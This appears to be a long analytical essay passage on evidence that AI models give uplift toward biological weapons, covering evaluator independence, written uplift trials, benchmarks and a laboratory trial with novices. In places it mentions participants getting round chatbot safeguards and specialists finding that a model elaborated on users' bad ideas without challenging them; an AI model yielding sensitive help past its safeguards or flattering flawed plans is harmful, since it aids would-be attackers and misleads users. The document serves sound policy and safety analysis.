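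Some critics also think the evaluators are too close to the companies to be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, had already disclosed that developers give METR free access to their models and that METR was open to limited donations from their employees, which it now refuses.

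Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published conditions for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He found the same names recurring across its members. Page Hedley, who heads one of them, Guidelight, had previously advised OpenAI and run Longview's AI programme. Bak-Coleman thinks claims that AI will destroy humanity are crankish, so he distrusts the evaluators' outlook as well as their friendships. Gyges worries instead that evaluators are too gentle with Anthropic. Both could be right about the conflict of interest, but it cannot be making the same test results both too alarming and too reassuring.

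The money has also begun to come from AI companies. Pirate Wires (2026) estimates that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to charity could be worth well over $100 billion once the companies go public. TNW's article on Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding observes that the money comes from the same few companies, whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets. Those who rely on this money benefit when the companies' shares rise, so they have a reason to want thresholds that are easy to pass.

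### Studies without a control group

In late 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made a version of the funding charge that was more serious because it concerned the quality of the research. 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* checked every source on biological weapons cited in a GovAI paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The GovAI paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download and alter. It was not about thresholds, but its argument, like the biological thresholds, depended on uplift.

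1a3orn wanted evidence that a model supplies information people can't easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that lacking this information is what stops them. If materials, equipment and testing make up 99.9% of the difficulty, a perfect chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1%.

Most of the sources failed the first test. GovAI's paper cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the model's ability to re-engineer harmful compounds, but those compounds were already available online. In another example, a tester gave GPT-4 four specialist tools and got it to order a chemical resembling a cancer drug. The paper also cited an overview of AI and biological misuse, which left open whether chatbots teach these subjects any better than a search engine.

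1a3orn thought Anthropic had the best evidence. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a would-be attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It said the effect was probably small but might become serious within two to three years. Anthropic published this conclusion but not the data, so nobody outside the company could see the evidence. 1a3orn accepted this as "more than zero evidence" but did not think it was a basis for a law.

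In the experiment that policy papers cited most, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and offered advice on obtaining them. The study had no comparison group using a search engine, and the researchers did not discuss how much of the material a beginner could have found with one. The Center for AI Safety still cited the study as proof that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions.

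A second SecureBio study came out while 1a3orn was writing. People with some training in biology used Meta's Llama 2 to investigate how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They had the ordinary model and a version that the researchers had stripped of its safeguards and trained further on virology papers. The participants found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had compiled the full list themselves from public sources, and again they had no comparison group that used only the internet.

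After 1a3orn and others objected, the researchers revised the paper to say that the extra training had taught the model nothing useful. They reported no experiment comparing a model with the training to one without it.

Neither study had a control group, so researchers could show that a chatbot answers dangerous questions but could not have found that it makes no difference. 1a3orn argued that nobody can gather evidence for a conclusion without also risking evidence against it. That criticism is correct regardless of who funded the studies.

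1a3orn then noted that Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, the overview's author (a $77,000 grant), the Center for AI Safety (at least $4 million) and GovAI itself (at least $5 million). 1a3orn offered two explanations. The funder might have honestly wanted to know the answer and overlooked a flaw in the design, after which policy writers overstated the results. Or it might have wanted, and got, research just good enough for a footnote. In the comments on the article, 1a3orn agreed that an explanation between these two, involving less intent, was plausible.

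The grant records support the more innocent reading. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio its $1.4 million for work on biotechnology in general. A commenter who had spent 18 months at another organisation it funds could recall only one request from the funder for specific work, when Karnofsky wanted case studies of safety standards. That request is more relevant to thresholds than any of the biology grants, but a funder can ask how other industries set standards without deciding what the researchers will conclude.

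Researchers also face subtler pressures, since those who depend on one large donor can easily guess what it finds interesting without being told. In the discussion under Muehlhauser's post, one critic argued that openly criticising Moskovitz could make a grant from Good Ventures less likely. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy, but said he recommended such work to other donors. He also posted examples of staff and grantees criticising the AI companies.

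### Present models and future ones

A co-author of the Llama 2 study replied to 1a3orn and conceded the main point. The co-author agreed that, without a control group using Google, the paper did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. Such a group would have made the work considerably more rigorous, but the team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it.

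The author still defended the paper's claim about future models, arguing that a chatbot can act as a cheap expert who explains a protocol or works out why an experiment failed, which a pile of journal articles can't do. The author recalled asking senior students this kind of question when starting out in a synthetic biology lab. The author ended the reply by asking whether sceptics would bet that language models would have almost no effect on drug development or biology research over the next three to ten years. Those who wouldn't, the author said, should explain why weapons research would be different. The author also pointed out that 1a3orn counted the cancer cures that future models might bring but judged the weapons risk by current models.

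1a3orn answered that most useful laboratory questions look innocent, so a closed model with safeguards would answer them too. A tool that speeds up all lab work by 40%, as a spreadsheet might, would probably do more good than harm. This is a decent argument against banning open models in particular, but it is weaker against thresholds, which also apply to closed models and can trigger restrictions on those laboratory questions.

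Other commenters accused 1a3orn of attacking a claim nobody had made. A footnote in GovAI's paper said that its authors did not consider existing models too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. 1a3orn admitted to having paid too little attention to this, but pointed to another passage, which called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. The paper asked governments to act soon on a danger but declined to say when it might arrive. The early thresholds are ambiguous in the same way. If a developer says that its models are not dangerous yet but may be soon, the current model can't refute the claim, and later models can't confirm it unless there is a test that the claim could fail.

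A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the job, added that biosecurity researchers withhold some evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. The employee granted that someone who misreads a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws based on secret evidence must be beyond reproach in everything they do show, and should pay critics to work with them. It is reasonable to withhold instructions that could help an attacker, but that doesn't excuse leaving a control group out of a study.

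On the evidence available in 2023, 1a3orn was right. The published research did not show that chatbots gave novices meaningful help with weapons, and Anthropic adopted its first biological threshold based on private testing and a forecast. Testing later models could show whether the forecast was accurate.

### Did the funders get the answers they wanted?

Organisations that Open Philanthropy supports have published reassuring conclusions several times, which they should not have done if it were buying alarming ones. The SecureBio author had hoped that forthcoming work from RAND would clear up the risks "or lack thereof". By then RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. In January 2024 RAND published a controlled study that found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a chatbot. Open Philanthropy had also supported the Future of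 Humanity Institute at Oxford. 1a3orn cited a researcher from the institute for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological weapon.

The largest laboratory trial so far, which the research group Active Site published in 2026, had backers with opposing interests. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund that works on preventing biological catastrophes, both supported it. The developers would presumably welcome evidence that their products are harmless, while a biosecurity fund has more reason to expect danger. The trial found no significant advantage for novices with AI on its main measure, and Active Site published that result even though it ran against what Sentinel Bio might have expected.

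Published null results make it hard to believe that the funders suppress findings they dislike, but funding could still bias which questions get studied. People who worry about engineered pandemics pay for studies of engineered pandemics, so researchers know much more about whether a chatbot helps a novice in the lab than about how many useful experiments a biology filter blocks. Accelerationists who want to know how much the filters block could fund that research, and Andreessen's firm has the money to do so.

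### Governments and the same dangers

The Trump administration is a useful test because few governments have been more hostile to effective altruism. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful models could soon pose national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It told federal officials to evaluate frontier models for these risks and called for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. David Sacks, one of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction, was denouncing the "Doomer Industrial Complex" four months later.

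China's national AI safety framework, which a standards committee first published in 2024, also lists the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons, and Moskovitz's grants are unlikely to explain that.

European governments' use of the developers' categories is weaker evidence of independent agreement than American use. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI, and METR gives technical help to the European AI Office. British and European officials who adopt the categories may therefore be repeating advice from the same people. American officials could also have absorbed some of that advice through RAND or former Horizon fellows, but they had strong political reasons to reject it.

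This agreement covers only the categories. A government can believe that AI might help a terrorist and still think Anthropic's threshold is in the wrong place. The Action Plan also did not include automated AI research among its national security risks, though it is a central concern for the developers. It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that the threshold for automated AI research reflects the outlook of one intellectual movement.

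### Who pays for the backlash?

The campaign against AI safety groups has wealthy backers too. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend without limit), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. The Inquirer reported that Sacks had launched his own AI super PAC by April 2026. On the other side, the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

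Johnston said the accounts that drove the attacks of September 2026 included Leading the Future, another industry-linked group called Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, which does not disclose its donors. He also pointed to the podcast *All-In*, which has ties to both the White House and Innovation Council Action. The funding of some of these groups is documented, and so is their heavy posting. But Johnston infers from the timing and the overlap that they coordinated, much as Weiss-Blatt infers a top-down movement from a list of common donors.

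These backers have a larger and more immediate financial stake than Moskovitz has in a biology grant, because a threshold that delays a release costs investors money. But Andreessen published his case against the doomers two years before Leading the Future existed. 1a3orn's objection about control groups also predates the industry's political funds, and it weakened the case for the early thresholds more than anything the super PACs have paid for.

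## What do written tests show about AI help with biological weapons?

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study with a control group, which the chatbot studies of 2023 had lacked. Participants wrote down how they would carry out all or part of a biological attack, and experts graded the answers. The researchers then compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Most later research follows the same pattern because it is much cheaper than laboratory work and doesn't require handling pathogens.

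### The 2024 studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which researchers played the attackers. Each of the 12 main teams had three members, ideally including a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to language models. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan for one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Four teams could use only the internet, while the other eight could also use one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

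The teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No team, with or without a chatbot, wrote a plan good enough for an attacker to use.

With only 12 teams, though, the exercise could have detected only a large effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the chatbots could have raised scores by three-quarters of a point without the exercise detecting it. Who was on the team mattered much more. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with chatbots. Two, with little experience of biology or language models, came last and third from last. The third, which was skilled at getting round chatbots' restrictions, came first, but it owed its score mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, and fewer experts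 had graded its plan.

The chatbots' refusals also limit what the result shows. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. The other was more willing, but its teams lost time working around its restrictions and checking its answers. RAND measured how much a chatbot with safeguards helps people who mostly aren't experts at getting around them. A capability threshold is about what the model could do if its safeguards failed or someone stole its weights, so a developer can't use results from a model with safeguards as evidence that the model doesn't need them.

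OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. The biologists in that half got a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students got the public one. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of making a weapon.

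On a ten-point accuracy scale, GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists also had a more helpful model, so their larger gain doesn't show that experts benefit more than students. About 10% of the students' conversations with GPT-4 contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the biologists'.

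OpenAI compared its groups on several measures and tasks, and with enough comparisons, some will look significant by luck. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts the public criticism that followed. The critics had a reasonable point, because the correction reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself thought a missed danger could be far worse than a false alarm. But researchers who pick their best measure after seeing the results can easily fool themselves. At most, the study suggests a small benefit for experts with an unrestricted GPT-4.

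Walsh also thought both organisations had overstated their findings. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by non-state actors, although it had tested only planning.

### Models that beat the virologists

Benchmark results soon looked much more alarming. In April 2025, SecureBio and its collaborators released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about solving practical problems in virology, many of them with images. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions chosen to match each expert's own specialism, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recount. ("In silico" means on a computer.)

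The experts averaged only 22%, but that score understates their knowledge. To answer a question, a person or model must identify every true statement in a list of four to ten. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one independently and is right 74% of the time would get only 22% of whole questions right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22). Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, which on the same assumption means being right about 89% of individual statements. The model is clearly better, but the gap in knowledge is smaller than the gap in scores.

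These results still count against one version of the accelerationist objection. In 2023, 1a3orn asked for evidence that models supply something people cannot easily find online. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, so the models outperformed specialists who could search the internet. A benchmark does not show whether a beginner could get the same answers from the model and recognise which ones matter.

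Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, recruited 57 biology novices and compared how well they did with AI and with the internet alone on eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could switch among several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They were 4.16 times as accurate as those without AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

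This is the clearest evidence that AI helps novices on written tests, since even the bottom of the interval is a large effect. But all the multiple-choice and short written answers came from only ten of the 57 participants. These ten had no science background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than an ordinary novice would. A few also found the questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers then stopped collecting data early for one of the benchmarks.

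Nearly 90% of participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, whereas the RAND teams had complained of such difficulty two years earlier. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore understate what the same model would contribute once people learn to use it, or once it can do more of the work itself.

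### Anthropic's trials with plans and protocols

Anthropic has run the longest series of written trials, and one of them contributed to the first activation of a biological threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

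*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier studies and reports that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time. Anthropic put Opus 4 under stronger safeguards and left Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones.

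The trial alone would have been a weak basis for that decision, because one or two unusually able participants can move the average a long way in groups this small. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also cites Opus 4's stronger results on tasks about acquiring viruses, and outside testers who found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The activation was precautionary, and Anthropic wrote that it might return to the weaker safeguards if further testing allowed. The written tests were good evidence that the new model was more capable than the last one, but much weaker evidence that a novice could now build a weapon.

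Anthropic later tested trained scientists instead of novices. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) for reconstructing a virus. They scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone.

The trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, used a similar task. The participants were again biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours. The 12 who used the model, without its safeguards, averaged 64% of the available marks, while the six with only the internet averaged 37%. Anthropic described the difference as significant. Graders also checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3, and even the best had two. Anthropic had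 decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

Comparisons between these trials are less reliable than comparisons within them. The ratio for Mythos Preview is 1.73, lower than for the older Claude Opus 4.5, but the two trials had different control groups and deadlines. Participants with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than participants with its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6). Newer models may have been no better at this task for a while, or the groups may have been too small to tell.

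In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. This exercise is relevant to Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The graders judged that no plan was both likely to succeed and helped a lot by the model, and they thought the results were similar to those for earlier models. Anthropic describes no control group for this exercise, so the graders judged how much the model had helped by impression.

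Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question the model. The median specialist thought it saved an expert meaningful time, and none gave it the top rating, which was for rare insights that few experts could provide. The specialists complained that it preferred complicated schemes to simple ones, sounded equally confident about established facts and guesses, and elaborated on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. Several said it helped most in fields they knew least about. One of them said this might be because people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field. Novices who report that a chatbot was useful may have missed its mistakes for the same reason.

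In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A few months later Anthropic judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either.

### A larger trial with a weaker result

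The largest written trial comes from Amazon, which sells its own Nova models. Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, about 140 of whom worked on biology. The biology participants had taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in the field. Each played a lone attacker with a small budget, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

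One group used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and another had only ordinary internet search. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Amazon counted the model's help as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans and when they improved existing ones.

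Biology did not meet this standard, but radiological weapons did, so Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters until a repeat of the test no longer showed material help. The null result in biology deserves more weight than RAND's because it comes from more than ten times as many plans, and the graders did not know which ones involved AI. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without AI, so some of any improvement could have come from having more time. This flaw makes the null result more convincing, because it would tend to exaggerate the model's benefit and the biology plans still fell short.

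But Amazon's rule could also miss real help. If a model helped people write a first draft but did little for people who already had one, the help would not count. The result also concerns only one Amazon model, and the experts rated its teaching as equal to a specialist's in only 19% of the biology cases, compared with 69% in chemistry. We can infer little about Mythos Preview from this result, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's trial, which used a different model, trained biologists and a narrower task. Together the trials suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the model and the task, which makes it hard to give a general answer.

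### Why a good plan is weak evidence

In all these studies, a high mark means that an expert judged a written answer to be good. The most sceptical set of ratings in Amazon's trial put the AI-assisted biology plans' average chance of delivering a weapon at 7%. Researchers can't check that estimate because they aren't allowed to carry out the plans. A plan also doesn't provide most of what an attacker needs, including practical skill, suitable equipment, money and the ability to avoid the police. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting tips were already easier to find online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism is rare. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was more likely to be the obstacle than a lack of information.

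Some of the improvement may also come from how fully participants write up their answers. OpenAI noted that language models produce long answers full of relevant detail, while people searching the internet do not write down everything they find. A grader who awards marks for completeness may therefore give the chatbot group higher scores for recording facts that both groups knew.

Average marks are also a poor guide to success because success depends on getting all 18 critical points right. An average of 4.3 critical failures means that participants with Mythos Preview got each point right about 76% of the time. If the points were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. At Anthropic's warning level of 1.8 failures, each point would be right 90% of the time, and the chance of a flawless protocol would be about 15%. Real mistakes are not independent,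 so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a large gain in marks can leave the chance of success close to zero. Once most of the mistakes are gone, a small further gain in marks can multiply that chance about twentyfold.

The written trials can overstate the danger because they leave out the laboratory work needed to turn even a flawless protocol into a virus. Anthropic stresses that this step remains hard for experts. The trials can also understate the danger because they give participants no chance to learn from failure. A real attacker with a flawed protocol could notice that something had gone wrong, ask the model why and try again over many months.

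### Do the models already raise the risk?

The best-known sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), examined the published evidence and concluded that existing language models posed no immediate biological risk. The reviewers came from universities, research institutes and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral AI.

Peppin and colleagues mainly argue that a biological attacker must complete several steps, which are to form the intention, find the information, obtain materials, produce the agent, test it and release it. Research had mostly shown that language models could help with information, and no experiment had connected that help to success in the later steps. As 1a3orn had argued a year earlier, such help matters little if the later steps are the hard part. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to study the whole process and to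 give more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

They also noticed that few people had produced the evidence, since three of the four language model studies they tabulated had involved the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. Deloitte bought the firm in April 2024 and was grading plans for Anthropic a year later. This overlap does not necessarily mean the results were biased, especially as two of the three studies found no significant effect and Anthropic reported only "minor uplift" for the third. But if the firm was wrong about what makes a good plan, the mistake could affect several studies at once.

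The review was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, though it gave too much weight to the lack of statistical significance. A small study that finds no significant effect often can't rule one out, and the experts in OpenAI's study did score higher with GPT-4. The reviewers also wrote that it "would be irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase biological risk in the future, so their paper gives little support to anyone who thinks thresholds are pointless. The trials in its table cover models only up to GPT-4 and Claude 3. The review also discusses OpenAI's own tests of the later o1 models, but it came out before any of the positive results from 2025 and 2026.

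Six months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that models of 2024 were already dangerous. They mainly disputed the belief that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. If that belief is true, a chatbot can't supply the skill a novice lacks. They argued that people without formal training have managed difficult technical work from written sources. One of their examples is the Norwegian ultranationalist who made his own explosives for his attack in 2011.

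They then listed the steps and skills that someone could describe in words, which they called "elements of success", and tested whether models could describe them. They concluded that Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could accurately guide a user through making a known virus. They favoured better benchmarks but thought it might already be too late for benchmarks to make much difference.

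Brent and McKelvey are right that sceptics often treat tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier when it partly depends on how good the instructions are, but their evidence for the stronger conclusion is thin. The bomber shows that one determined amateur succeeded at chemistry. His case doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or whether work with living material tolerates mistakes as well as chemistry does. Accurate instructions are also only a written result. Testing whether a novice can follow them takes laboratory trials such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which had 153 participants.

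Both papers argue that benchmarks are inadequate, but for opposite reasons. Peppin and colleagues think a high score exaggerates the danger because benchmarks don't test the rest of the chain. Brent and McKelvey think benchmarks don't capture how much a model can help both beginners and skilled people. For thresholds, the disagreement is largely about timing. Anthropic acted at least one generation of models too late if Brent and McKelvey are right, but early if Peppin and colleagues' judgement still held in May 2025. Written evidence since then counts against the view that AI adds nothing to an internet search, but it has not shown that the later stages of the chain are easy.

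Sceptics can also no longer say that no misuse has been reported. In March 2024, Walsh wrote that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic presented several cases of scientific researchers using its models in this way. These cases are evidence that some people with training will try, which the written trials assume.

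### What only the developers can check

Outsiders can read the averages from most of these studies but very little of the material behind them.

| Study | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Each team's scores and the grading scale | The plans and the names of the two chatbots |
| OpenAI, 2024 | The method, results and score data | Most of the tasks and the marking scheme |
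| Zhang and colleagues | The method, results and two public question sets | Answers to the private question sets |
| Gupta and colleagues | The method, decision rules and results | The plans and the name of the model |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Group sizes, average results and an outline of the marking | The protocols, the plans and the full marking scheme |

The problem is worst when a developer uses a trial to decide whether its own model has crossed a threshold. In Anthropic's trials, only the company and the contractors it chooses can see whether a protocol with four critical failures was nearly right or hopeless. Anthropic also keeps the details of its biological threat models secret to avoid giving attackers ideas, so outsiders can't tell whether the trial tasks match the attacks it fears most.

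Benchmarks are easier to interpret than other tests because their makers usually publish example questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It also found that the companies had published too little about their other tests for readers to work out what a result meant. Controlled trials were also rare. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a controlled trial only for Anthropic.

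SecureBio runs private tests for developers without giving them the answers, and it keeps another set of questions that it shares with nobody. If a model does much worse on the hidden questions, SecureBio can suspect that the model saw the other questions in training. This protects the scores from tampering, but the public still has to trust SecureBio.

Independent researchers would need the developers' help to repeat the trials. Walsh observed that universities and non-profits do not automatically get access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, which are the ones that matter for a threshold. Companies have that access, but they also have a commercial interest in the results.

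In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but objected that the verdict depended on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as autonomy, but disclosed no such check for biology. It could have arranged one, since SecureBio had already reviewed non-public evidence behind one of the company's risk reports.

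## What do laboratory trials show about AI help for novices?

Researchers can learn whether beginners could carry out a written protocol only by testing them in a laboratory, and they have rarely tested more than ten at a time. The exception is a trial that Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and published in February 2026. It is the best evidence either side has about novices, and its result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it.

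### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from the biological sciences. A computer program randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

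The participants attempted five tasks that imitated, with harmless materials, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were a warm-up in handling small amounts of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA. Active Site told the participants what result it wanted but not how to get it. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included items they did not need, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

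People in the AI group could switch among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers had turned off their filters for dangerous requests, so refusals were much less of a problem than in RAND's exercise. A firewall blocked the internet group's access to chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. That group therefore had roughly the tools available in 2021, which is the baseline OpenAI uses for its biological threshold.

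One of the models was Claude Opus 4. A month before the trial began, Anthropic had put it under stronger safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model had reached its first biological threshold. The trial is therefore a check on that decision, though a rough one, because Claude models accounted for about a quarter of the group's AI use.

Active Site took steps to keep its own hopes from biasing the results. Couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the assessors did not know who had used AI. The researchers also registered in advance that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They later relaxed the criterion for success in virus production, but they did so before they knew who was in which group.

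### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was high (0.759) partly because Active Site tested only whether the AI group did better. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
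| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |

The ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so 1 means no difference. The interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. For the main measure, it runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which is too wide to show whether AI helped or hurt. The interval for the difference in percentage points is more informative. Its upper limit for the AI group's lead is 6.9 points, whereas Active Site had designed the trial around a lead of 21.6 points. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a gain that large, but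 it does not rule out a doubling of a low success rate.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The P-value was 0.059, just above the customary cut-off of 0.05, and the interval runs from a 3% lower success rate to a 62% higher one. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Active Site tested several tasks in two sets of participants without correcting for the number of comparisons, a correction OpenAI had made in 2024. A test that also allowed for AI doing harm would also roughly double both P-values. Still, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so a modest benefit on this task is likely.

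Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main result by coincidence.) The interval allows for anything from AI making success a quarter less likely to making it 2.6 times as likely. A fourfold gain is very unlikely, although novices with AI had been about four times as accurate on written biology questions. For the three core tasks together, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Reporting that AI makes novices 42% more successful, without giving the interval, would greatly overstate what the trial found.

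People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 recorded steps. But these leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. Some early steps were also very easy, such as starting a task or asking for materials, whether or not they were the right ones.

### Why a null result is not proof of no effect

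Active Site had expected about 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. If those figures had been right, a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only nine people across the two groups succeeded, so one or two lucky participants can change the result.

After the trial, the researchers calculated its chance of detecting gains of different sizes, expressed as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of success (the number of people who succeed for each person who fails) double. That would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%.

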